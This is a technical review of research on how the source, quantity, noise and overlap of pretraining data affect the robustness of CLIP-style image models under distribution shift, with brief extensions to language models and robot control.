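These models were not very accurate, which weakens the test somewhat. The best model trained on full Flickr captions classified 31.5% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly and only 2.7% of a set of sketches. The model trained on class labels reached 48.7% on ImageNet. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a standard phrase containing the class name, accuracy rose to 50.5%, again without a gain in effective robustness.

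They also tried the reverse, removing almost all the language from a dataset that does make CLIP more robust. YFCC-15M contains about 14.8 million Flickr images with English text. They took a network pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give two altered copies of the same image similar vectors. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.69 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The resulting network's effective robustness was close to that of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. It had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

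This result counts slightly against Ruan and colleagues' explanation of CLIP's robustness. They argued that captions can link a photograph of a dog to a drawing of one, and that altered copies of an image cannot. The result doesn't refute them, because the fine-tuning labels came from captions and could have provided the same link. But it does show that a network can get most of the benefit without learning from full sentences.

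Fang and colleagues also applied several other contrastive methods to ImageNet images alone, which produced little or no effective robustness. They then tested more than a hundred variations of CLIP's text prompts. Some increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. They ruled out the number of images as an explanation for CLIP's robustness by citing Taori, Miller and their colleagues, who found that more data from the same distribution only moves models along the line.

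The remaining possible explanation is the distribution of the training images. Models trained on YFCC consistently had more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse, but their experiments show only that the source of the images matters. YFCC and ImageNet differ in more than diversity, including how people selected the pictures and how common each class is, and none of the experiments varied diversity on its own.

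Captions may still help with other problems. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) used ImageNet-Captions to study datasets in which some classes are much more common than others, and found that a frozen, pretrained text encoder made models more accurate and less biased.

### Different sources help with different shifts

Fang and colleagues compared only two main datasets. Later in 2022, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues extended the comparison to six sources of image-text pairs in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models with the same type of image encoder on each source and tested them zero-shot, with ImageNet as the reference distribution. The shifted test sets were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other depictions) and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds.

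| Source | Origin | Image-text pairs | Where it did especially well |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | – |
| LAION | Web pages | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock photography site | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | – |

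No source was best on every shift, and careful curation, such as Wikipedia's, did not guarantee robustness. The source made no difference on ImageNetV2, where models from all six sources lay on the same line. Testing on ImageNetV2 alone would therefore have missed the effect of the source.

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing two data sources gave intermediate robustness instead of combining the sources' strengths. When they trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between those of the two sources, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as they changed the proportions. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the 15-million-pair mixture, so the additional data did not make up for diluting the more robust source.

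They explain this with a simple model. Each dataset has two classes, whose average inputs point in opposite directions, θ and −θ, with random noise added. A linear classifier estimates the direction from n training examples with d dimensions each. When n and d are both large,

probit of test accuracy = cos(angle between training and test directions) × ρ_test × (ρ_train × √(n/d) / ξ)

where ρ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise in each dataset, and ξ depends on the training algorithm. The last bracket is the same for both test sets, so it cancels out when one divides the shifted probit by the reference probit. The ratio is the slope of the line, and it depends on the training data only through their direction.

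Suppose that ρ_test and the bracket both equal 1, and that the cosine is 0.8 for the reference test set and 0.4 for the shifted one. The accuracies are then 78.8% and 65.5%. Quadrupling the number of training examples doubles the probits and raises the accuracies to 94.5% and 78.8%, but the slope is still 0.5. A different source, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, has a slope of 0.75. At the same reference accuracy of 78.8%, its accuracy on the shifted data is 72.6%.

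A classifier trained on an equal mixture of the two sources learns the average of their directions. If the signals are equally strong, its slope is (0.4 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.8), or 0.625, which lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Dilution is unavoidable in this model because a linear classifier has only one direction. The theorem does not guarantee this for a deep network, which could in principle learn separate features for photographs and sketches, but the deep networks in the experiments showed the same dilution.

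The resulting recommendation is to test each source separately and take more data from the better ones. Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to predict the effect of a mixture without training a model on it. When they averaged the outputs of models trained separately on each source, the combined predictions fell on the same line as those of a model trained on the mixture. They also proved, for the linear model, that filtering a dataset with a more robust classifier improves the slope. LAION's creators had used an OpenAI CLIP model as a similar filter, removing pairs whose image and text vectors were too far apart, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether this made models trained on LAION more robust.

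Mixing sources may still be worthwhile when the shift is not known in advance. RedCaps is the best choice for ObjectNet and Shutterstock is the best for sketches, so a mixture avoids relying entirely on the worse source in either case.

### Fine-tuning gives a different picture

In 2023, Ramanujan and colleagues studied a similar question by fine-tuning several kinds of network on the 129,809 training photographs of iWildCam, the WILDS camera-trap dataset. On this task, ImageNet-pretrained models lie on a clearly higher line than models trained from scratch. The experiments change the pretraining data and test how much of this advantage remains.

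| Change to the pretraining data | Held fixed | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer images, down to 5,000 | 1,000 equally common classes | Fell steadily; 25,000 images still gave a clear benefit, but 5,000 gave practically none |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into as few as five | The images | Fell slightly with 232 classes and again with 17; five classes still gave a clear benefit |
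| Only animals or only objects | About 600,000 images | About the same |
| Four times fewer classes, each with four times more images | 60,000 or 300,000 images in total | No difference |
| A third as many subclasses within each broad class | The broad classes and the number of images | No difference |
| iNaturalist (wildlife photographs) instead of ImageNet | 150,000 images in 1,000 equally common classes | About the same |
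| Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | The number of images | Much lower, but better than training from scratch |

Ramanujan and colleagues reduced the number of classes in two ways, and only merging classes had an effect. When they merged classes, the photographs stayed the same, but the network was no longer trained to distinguish similar things, such as terriers and spaniels. When they dropped classes and added photographs to the rest, the network was still trained to make fine distinctions among the remaining classes. So the detail in the labels seems to matter a little, and the number of different things in the photographs hardly at all.

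The most surprising result is that pretraining on objects such as furniture and vehicles gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on animals, even though all the downstream photographs are of wildlife. Animals in the background of the object photographs are unlikely to explain this, since only 1.1% of a carefully relabelled sample contained both. Pretraining on animals gave slightly higher F1 scores, but this moved models along the line rather than above it.

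The content of the images matters to some degree, since even ten times as many fractals produced much less robustness than natural-looking images. Pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, did as well as photographs at 150,000 images but slightly worse at 1.2 million. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that additional pictures added little variety because the generated objects were too neatly centred and the scenes too uncluttered.

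They conclude that quantity is the most important factor, but their results suggest that its benefit levels off. Going from 25,000 images to ImageNet's 1.28 million clearly improved effective robustness. They also fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million image-text pairs from YFCC, 15 million from LAION and 400 million from OpenAI's dataset. All of these models lay on the same line as the ImageNet-pretrained models, so even using over 300 times as many images as ImageNet brought no further gain.

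### Is it the source or the quantity?

These findings appear to conflict. Fang, Nguyen and their colleagues found that the source of the data, not its quantity, determines robustness. Ramanujan and colleagues found that quantity matters most and that the source hardly matters among natural photographs. The three papers share an author, Ludwig Schmidt, and use the same measure of robustness, so different definitions don't explain the conflict.

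The most obvious difference is that most of the CLIP experiments tested the networks zero-shot, while Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned them first. An appendix to their paper offers some support for this explanation. They trained CLIP on 10, 50 or 100 million pairs from LAION and tested it zero-shot, and the quantity of data made no significant difference to the line on either of the two shifts they tried. However, the effect of quantity they found after fine-tuning appeared with far smaller datasets, so the two results differ in scale as well as in the use of fine-tuning. They suspect that a difference larger than tenfold might be necessary to reveal an effect in zero-shot use.

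The work on mixtures suggests why fine-tuning would make quantity more important. A fine-tuned model has learned from two datasets, one in pretraining and one downstream. With only 5,000 pretraining images, the model has learned almost everything from the camera traps and lies on the line of models trained from scratch. More pretraining images increase the influence of pretraining, much as changing the proportions of YFCC and LAION moved a CLIP model from one line to the other. In zero-shot use, the model doesn't learn from a downstream dataset, so more images from the same pretraining source only make it more accurate. This explanation fits the results, but none of the three papers tested it.

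The effect of pretraining data also depends on the distribution shift. In zero-shot use, the source made no difference on ImageNetV2 but a large difference on sketches. After fine-tuning, whether pretraining improves robustness at all depends on the task. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned networks on DomainNet, which has pictures of the same classes in several styles, ImageNet pretraining usually didn't move the line. The clearest exception was a shift from infographics to sketches. On that shift, merging ImageNet's classes into 232 removed almost all of the benefit, whereas on the camera traps it had reduced the benefit only slightly. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave about as much robustness as pretraining on 150,000, though all of ImageNet gave much more.

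ImageNet and iNaturalist both consist mostly of ordinary photographs, and probably neither contains many pictures that resemble camera-trap images. Web sources are likely to vary much more in how many drawings and product photographs they contain. Some of the effect of the pretraining source on performance on sketches could therefore come from sketches in the pretraining data. Other researchers have examined this possibility by removing pretraining images that resemble the test set.

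In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), switching from ImageNet models to CLIP models improved fine-tuned performance on a camera-trap dataset. This is compatible with Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that CLIP models stay on the ImageNet line, since a model can become more accurate by moving up the line without gaining effective robustness.

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports a case where a model pretrained on more data did worse after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned CLIP model pretrained on 100 million LAION pairs had 43.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 28.6% across the shifted test sets. One pretrained on two billion pairs had 6.8% on ImageNet and averaged 4.8% on the shifted sets. Because its accuracy on ImageNet also fell, the second model seems to have forgotten most of what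 it knew about ImageNet's classes, which is a different failure from losing accuracy only when the data shift. In a separate test, a model pretrained on two billion pairs was less accurate on both ImageNet and the shifted data when it was fine-tuned on smaller subsets of ImageNet.

The findings therefore conflict less than they appear to, but the explanation is incomplete. Settling the question would require pretraining networks on datasets of several sizes from each of several sources, then testing every network on the same shifts, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. Until then, the source is the better-supported consideration for zero-shot use on ImageNet-like tasks. For fine-tuning on camera-trap photographs, almost any large collection of natural images seems to work.

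### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

All these experiments take the labels or captions as given, but many are wrong, especially in data from the web. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) deliberately added errors to the pretraining data. They pretrained one set of networks on ImageNet after replacing some labels with random other classes, and another set on YFCC-15M, using CLIP's method, after swapping some captions between images. The share of errors was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and the architecture did not change. They then trained linear probes on the frozen features, using correct downstream labels.

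On 14 downstream datasets without a shift, average accuracy improved slightly with 5% or 10% errors in the pretraining data and declined with more. To test under shift, Chen and colleagues trained the probes on photographs or sketches from DomainNet and tested them on its other styles. They also trained probes for the CLIP networks on ImageNet and tested them on variants of it. Accuracy on these shifted tests fell at 5% errors and kept falling as errors increased.

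A team that checked its pretrained network only on ordinary test data could therefore prefer the noisier dataset and end up with a less robust model. The size of the trade-off is hard to judge because the tests with and without a shift used mostly different datasets. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy rather than effective robustness. The errors in their pretraining data were random, while errors in web data often follow a pattern, such as captions that name the photographer's location instead of the object in the picture.

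To explain the difference, they examined how the feature vectors spread out. Singular value decomposition breaks the variation in a set of vectors into perpendicular directions, and each direction's singular value measures how much of the variation lies along it. Chen and colleagues summarise these values in two ways. Singular value entropy is high when the variation is spread evenly over many directions. The largest singular value ratio is

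LSVR = −log(largest singular value / sum of all singular values)

so, despite its name, it rises as the largest value becomes less dominant. If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.64 and the LSVR is 0.22. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the entropy is 1.09 and the LSVR is 0.92.

Errors in pretraining made the features more like the flatter pattern. Chen and colleagues think that a slight increase in entropy helps when there is no distribution shift because the features capture more detail, and that larger increases come from memorising the errors. Accuracy on the shifted data tended to be lower when LSVR was higher. They suggest that the dominant direction contains the information that transfers best between distributions, and that errors weaken this direction.

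That is a correlation, so they also tried changing the features. They placed a small network on top of the frozen extractor and trained it with penalties that preserved the original features, spread out the variation and strengthened the largest singular value. For a CLIP model pretrained on two billion LAION pairs, average accuracy on shifted data rose from 66.89% with a linear probe to 70.47%. The same small network without the penalties reached 69.50%, so most of the gain came from the additional layers. Because the penalties were applied together, it is unclear whether strengthening the largest singular value caused the rest.

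### Newer experiments with language models and robots

The work on images led researchers to ask whether pretraining data play the same role in language models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They measured loss rather than accuracy. Loss is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text, meaning the actual continuation of an ordinary passage or the right answer to a test question.

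Across the checkpoints of a given model, the losses on two datasets x and y follow a curve:

loss on y ≈ K × (loss on x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach with its pretraining data, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. This curve has the same role as the line in the image experiments, so the important training changes are those that produce a new curve instead of moving checkpoints along the old one.

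Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from a dataset called The Pile moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, had a minor effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text very differently. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once, and optimiser settings had almost no effect.

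The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after roughly eight billion tokens of training. The general text comes from five collections. The task loss is averaged over five tests, including MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Pretraining data | Model | General text | Task average | MMLU | HellaSwag |
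|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

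The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predict general text about equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu models have much lower loss on the tasks, mainly because of MMLU. The C4 models do slightly better on HellaSwag, so the best source depends on the test, as with CLIP. The choice between Mamba and Llama makes a smaller difference, though not always a negligible one. After the same FineWeb-Edu training, Mamba's loss on one science test was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73.

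These results extend the zero-shot findings to text but do not cover fine-tuning. They also give little information about how often a model answers correctly. For example, one Mamba model followed the curve on a difficult science test without scoring above chance. Some publicly released Llama models lay well off the expected curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same weights to encode tokens and to predict them, so a detail of the architecture may matter after all.

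A newer robot experiment does include fine-tuning, but no distribution shift afterwards. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) further pretrained GR00T N1.5, a released robot-control model, in simulated kitchens, then fine-tuned and tested it in ten other kitchens. With a tenth of the available fine-tuning data, the robot completed an average of 21.0% of tasks without the further pretraining, 34.7% after pretraining on human demonstrations of 50 tasks, and 40.0% after pretraining on demonstrations of 300 tasks. The larger set probably also contained more demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more varied tasks from that of more data.

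Adding 1,615 hours of automatically generated demonstrations, about four times as many hours as the human demonstrations, reduced average success from 40.0% to 35.9%. On multi-step tasks absent from pretraining, success fell from 32.3% to 22.7%. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the decline to the uneven quality of the generated demonstrations. With all the fine-tuning data, average success fell only from 52.5% to 51.1%.

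## How much robustness comes from overlap between pretraining and test data

A model that recognises sketches zero-shot may have learned general features of object shape, or it may have seen many sketches in pretraining. Either would put its accuracy on sketches above the trend for models trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test set for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but it may hardly be shifted for one trained on LAION. Fang, Nguyen and their colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to the source of its training images, but they did not separate the photographs in those sources from the drawings.

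### Removing the nearest neighbours

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tests whether CLIP does well because LAION contains images very like the test images. It measures the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors from an existing CLIP model. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Pairs with high values usually share both a subject and a style, such as two pencil drawings of a violin.

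The similarity between an ImageNet-Sketch image and its nearest LAION image predicted CLIP's accuracy well. CLIP classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when that similarity was around 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near duplicate. LAION had near duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet's training set had them for only 0.04%. The correlation between similarity and accuracy doesn't show that having similar images in LAION improves accuracy, because a simple, typical drawing of a violin is probably both easier to recognise and more likely to have similar images on the web.

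Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore changed the training data and retrained CLIP. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image. For example, if a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest ImageNet image, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. The pruned dataset was then exactly as far from each test image as ImageNet is.

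| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | None | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Pruned against six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by about five points. On the ImageNet line, a model with 68.34% accuracy on ImageNet would score only about 14% on sketches, and CLIP still scored some 30 points above that after pruning. Pruning against ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet changed accuracy on the matching test set by less than half a point. Close neighbours clearly helped with sketches, but they were not the main reason for CLIP's success. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that the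 procedure might delete sketches of dogs but leave sketches of other animals.

### Removing every drawing

The follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), tried to remove the whole domain. It divides images into natural images and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets by hand, based on texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Mixed and unclear cases formed a third group.

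They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION. For renditions, they used Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method of telling reference images from shifted ones. They set both classifiers strictly enough that 98% of the validation images each one accepted were correct. This left 57 million of the 200 million images classified as natural and 16 million as renditions. Several standard test sets also contained images of the wrong kind, so they cleaned those too. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

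| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them. The model with 13 million renditions is the cleaner comparison, because a random sample of LAION also contains many of the unclear images. Training on more photographs didn't close the gap. On most rendition test sets, the natural-only model was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on an equally large random sample, whether the training sets held 4 million images or 57 million.

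An accuracy of 17.81% is far better than guessing. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so networks do learn something about drawings from photographs. But some of the 17.81% may come from drawings left in the training data, since a filter with 98% precision could have wrongly kept about a million of the 57 million images.

On natural test sets such as ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles, the models trained only on natural images still had about the same effective robustness as ordinary LAION models. Drawings in the pretraining data therefore explain much of CLIP's robustness to drawings, but not its performance on ObjectNet.

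The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because removing near neighbours leaves most of a domain in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' strict classifiers identified at least 6.4% of the dataset pruned against six test sets as renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. Roughly three quarters of the renditions the classifiers could identify before pruning remained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that forecast time series. It tests the models on measurements made after they were trained and reports that familiarity with the domain still matters.

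### Learning from drawings of other things

CLIP kept 44.78% accuracy on sketches when trained without their closest neighbours, so it must have learned from other images. To recognise a sketch of a violin, for example, it may have combined what it learned from photographs of violins with what it learned from sketches of other objects. This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation.

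Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with smaller datasets whose drawings they controlled. They trained CLIP models on captioned photographs and added pictures from DomainNet in other styles. They then tested every model on the same sketches, with all of DomainNet's classes as possible answers. Except in the last row of the table, the training data included photographs of the sketched classes but no sketches of them.

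| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

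Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut. A model trained on sketches of cats but only photographs of dogs can learn that sketches never show dogs, and will then classify a sketched dog as a cat. When the training sketches showed only classes that were not possible answers, this shortcut did no harm and accuracy rose by about eight points.

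The best model trained without sketches of the tested classes reached 36.9%, compared with 44.3% for a model trained with them. The lower-scoring model's training data resembled the pruned LAION of 2023, which still had many styles and many sketches of other things. The model trained only on photographs resembled the natural-only model of 2024 and did about as badly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation could explain why the 2023 pruning did so little damage, but they have not tested this on LAION. Their own datasets contained between half a million and ten million images.

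Their models failed at one style, the rough doodles in DomainNet's Quickdraw collection. A model trained on several styles classified 50.7% of doodles correctly when its training data included doodles of the same class, but only 1.7% when it didn't. Removing all mention of style from the captions brought the final feature vectors of doodles closer to those of other pictures, yet accuracy on classes with no doodles in training fell to 0.7%. The network still processed doodles differently in its intermediate layers. Kempf and colleagues think it had learned a partly separate way of recognising doodles, which could not use what it had learned from photographs.

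### How often a concept appears

Overlap in content matters as well as overlap in style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as goldfish, from 27 downstream datasets. They counted how often each concept appeared in five pretraining datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

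For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pretraining pairs with the concept)

If b is ten percentage points, going from 100 pairs to 1,000 raises accuracy by ten points, but the next ten points take another 9,000 pairs and the ten after that another 90,000. The paper's title refers to this exponential need for data. Udandarao and colleagues argue that calling such performance "zero-shot" is misleading, because the models do well mainly on concepts that appear often in their pretraining data.

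To check that the effect of frequency was not just due to near duplicates, they removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test sets and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line relating accuracy to frequency remained. It also appeared for models trained on 30 million computer-generated image-text pairs, whose mix of concepts differed from the web's.

They then built a new test set, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to narrow for the larger models.

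These results don't prove that adding wormsnake pictures would raise accuracy on wormsnakes by the amount the line predicts. The analysis compares different concepts within a dataset, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake looks like several other small brown snakes, and people who post pictures of one may not know what to call it. The generated images weaken this objection, since their concept frequencies differ from the web's, but a fair test would change only the number of wormsnake pictures and retrain. The published lines also average over many concepts of similar frequency, so they don't show how much individual concepts deviate from the trend.

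Frequency also gives little information about robustness to a change of style, because a count of violin pictures doesn't separate photographs from drawings. A network could have been trained on a million photographs of violins and no drawings of them.

### Unseen combinations of familiar objects

No dataset could be large enough to include many examples of every combination of objects. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can handle combinations it has not seen in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using two standard collections of captioned photographs. For each CLIP model, they picked the captions whose objects had all appeared in its pretraining data, but never all together. The model succeeded on a caption if it ranked the matching photograph among its top ten.

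CLIP did nearly as well on the unseen combinations of objects as on those in its pretraining data. Wiedemer and colleagues also found that the geometric mean of the separate objects' frequencies predicted its success. For two objects, this is the square root of the product of their frequencies, so an object with a million pretraining images and one with 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000. Doubling the frequency of either object raises the mean by the same factor, but doubling the rare one takes only 100 more images. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur in the pretraining data.

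The test may be easier than it sounds, because a model can find "a violin on a tractor" by looking just for violins if only a few photographs in the collection contain one. A caption with three objects also counts as unseen even if every pair of those objects appeared together in the training data.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a less favourable result for generated images that contain pairs of concepts. It measures how much more often two words occur together in LAION's captions than their separate frequencies would suggest. For CLIP models trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from LAION, this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. There was an accuracy gap of 14% between the 5% of images with the most usual pairings and the 5% with the most unusual. CLIP can apparently recognise familiar objects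 in unusual combinations, but less accurately than in usual ones.

A network could achieve this kind of generalisation if its features for a combination were the sum of a part for each concept. In an invented example with colours and shapes, the vector for a blue circle would then equal

blue square + red circle − red square,

so a network that had seen the other three would already have the right vector for the fourth. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations would fix the vectors for all 100. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks on datasets that varied in size, in the number of concepts and in how many combinations they covered. More images of the same combinations were not enough. Networks that saw a wider range of combinations did learn this additive structure, and the paper proves that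 the structure allows perfect generalisation from a few combinations.

A year later, the same three researchers argued in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) that the additive structure is also necessary. They proved that, under standard training and their definition of successful generalisation, the parts for different concepts must also be perpendicular to each other. CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different loss) and DINO (trained on images without captions) only partly have this structure. Across existing representations, having more of it correlates with better generalisation to unseen combinations.

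### The choice of reference test set

Overlap also complicates the measurement of effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues introduced the measure, the main models above the line at high accuracies were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, so ImageNet is not quite the reference distribution for them.

Suppose two models both score 50% on a shifted test set. The one trained on ImageNet scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on held-out images from YFCC, while the one trained on YFCC scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on the YFCC images. With ImageNet as the reference, the ImageNet model seems to lose 20 points under the shift and the YFCC model seems to lose none. With YFCC as the reference, the result is reversed. A single reference test set therefore favours models trained on data unlike it, because they score lower on it and so are expected to score lower on the shifted set.

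In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues found this reversal in real models. YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the reference, and mostly below them when YFCC was. They therefore use both reference test sets at once and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(first reference accuracy) + w₂ × logit(second reference accuracy) + b

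The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% much as the probit does. The team fit the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b to models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so the team made reference test sets from held-out images whose text matched exactly one ImageNet class. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifts, in percentage points.

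| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |

On ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION models led the ImageNet models by 16 points when the formula used one reference, but were slightly behind when it used two. Adding a second reference never worsens the formula's fit to the original data, so Shi and colleagues also tested the formula on models they had not used in the fitting. For downloaded CLIP models trained on 400 million LAION pairs, the second reference reduced the average prediction error from 22.59 points to 2.63.

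The ranking of these additional models changed too. With one reference, the downloaded zero-shot models had an average effective robustness of 22.59 points, compared with −1.29 for LAION-pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. With two references, the fine-tuned models were slightly ahead, at 2.01 points against 1.30. But the fine-tuned models were pretrained on much smaller LAION samples, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

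Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness, but these models may still be better at recognising sketches. At least 7.9% of LAION consists of renditions, so a reference test set drawn from LAION probably contains some as well, and a model's score on that set already reflects how well it handles drawings. The correction therefore removes the part of CLIP's advantage that comes from handling drawings. It also assumes that the two reference distributions are closer to each other than to the shifted one, which is questionable when one of them includes drawings and the shift is to sketches. The correction can't be applied to OpenAI's original CLIP, because nobody outside the company can draw a test set from its private training data.

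## Experiments with misleading features in pretraining and fine-tuning data

Drawings in the pretraining data make a model better at recognising drawings. But pretraining data also contain misleading patterns, such as polar bears that nearly always stand on snow, and so do the smaller datasets that teams use for fine-tuning. A team with misleading fine-tuning data would like to know whether a good pretrained network offers any protection, while a team that has cleaned its fine-tuning data worries that the pretrained network will introduce misleading features. Researchers often call a model's reliance on a spurious feature a bias, which here can come from either the fine-tuning data or the pretrained network.

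### Misleading features in the fine-tuning data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a theorem about logistic regression that suggested pretraining helps only with inputs unlike the reference data. To test whether this holds for deep networks, they made four altered versions of ImageNet.

| Shift | Reference images | Shifted images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
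| Label shift | Half the classes are four times as common as the rest | The proportions are reversed | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They trained a network from scratch on each reference dataset and fit the baseline line to copies saved at different points in training. They then fine-tuned two pretrained networks of the same architecture, one of them a CLIP model. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tint and the flip, but almost none to the two in-support shifts, the spurious tint and the label shift. Training a linear probe before full fine-tuning, which Kumar and colleagues recommend for protecting good features, made no difference on either in-support shift.

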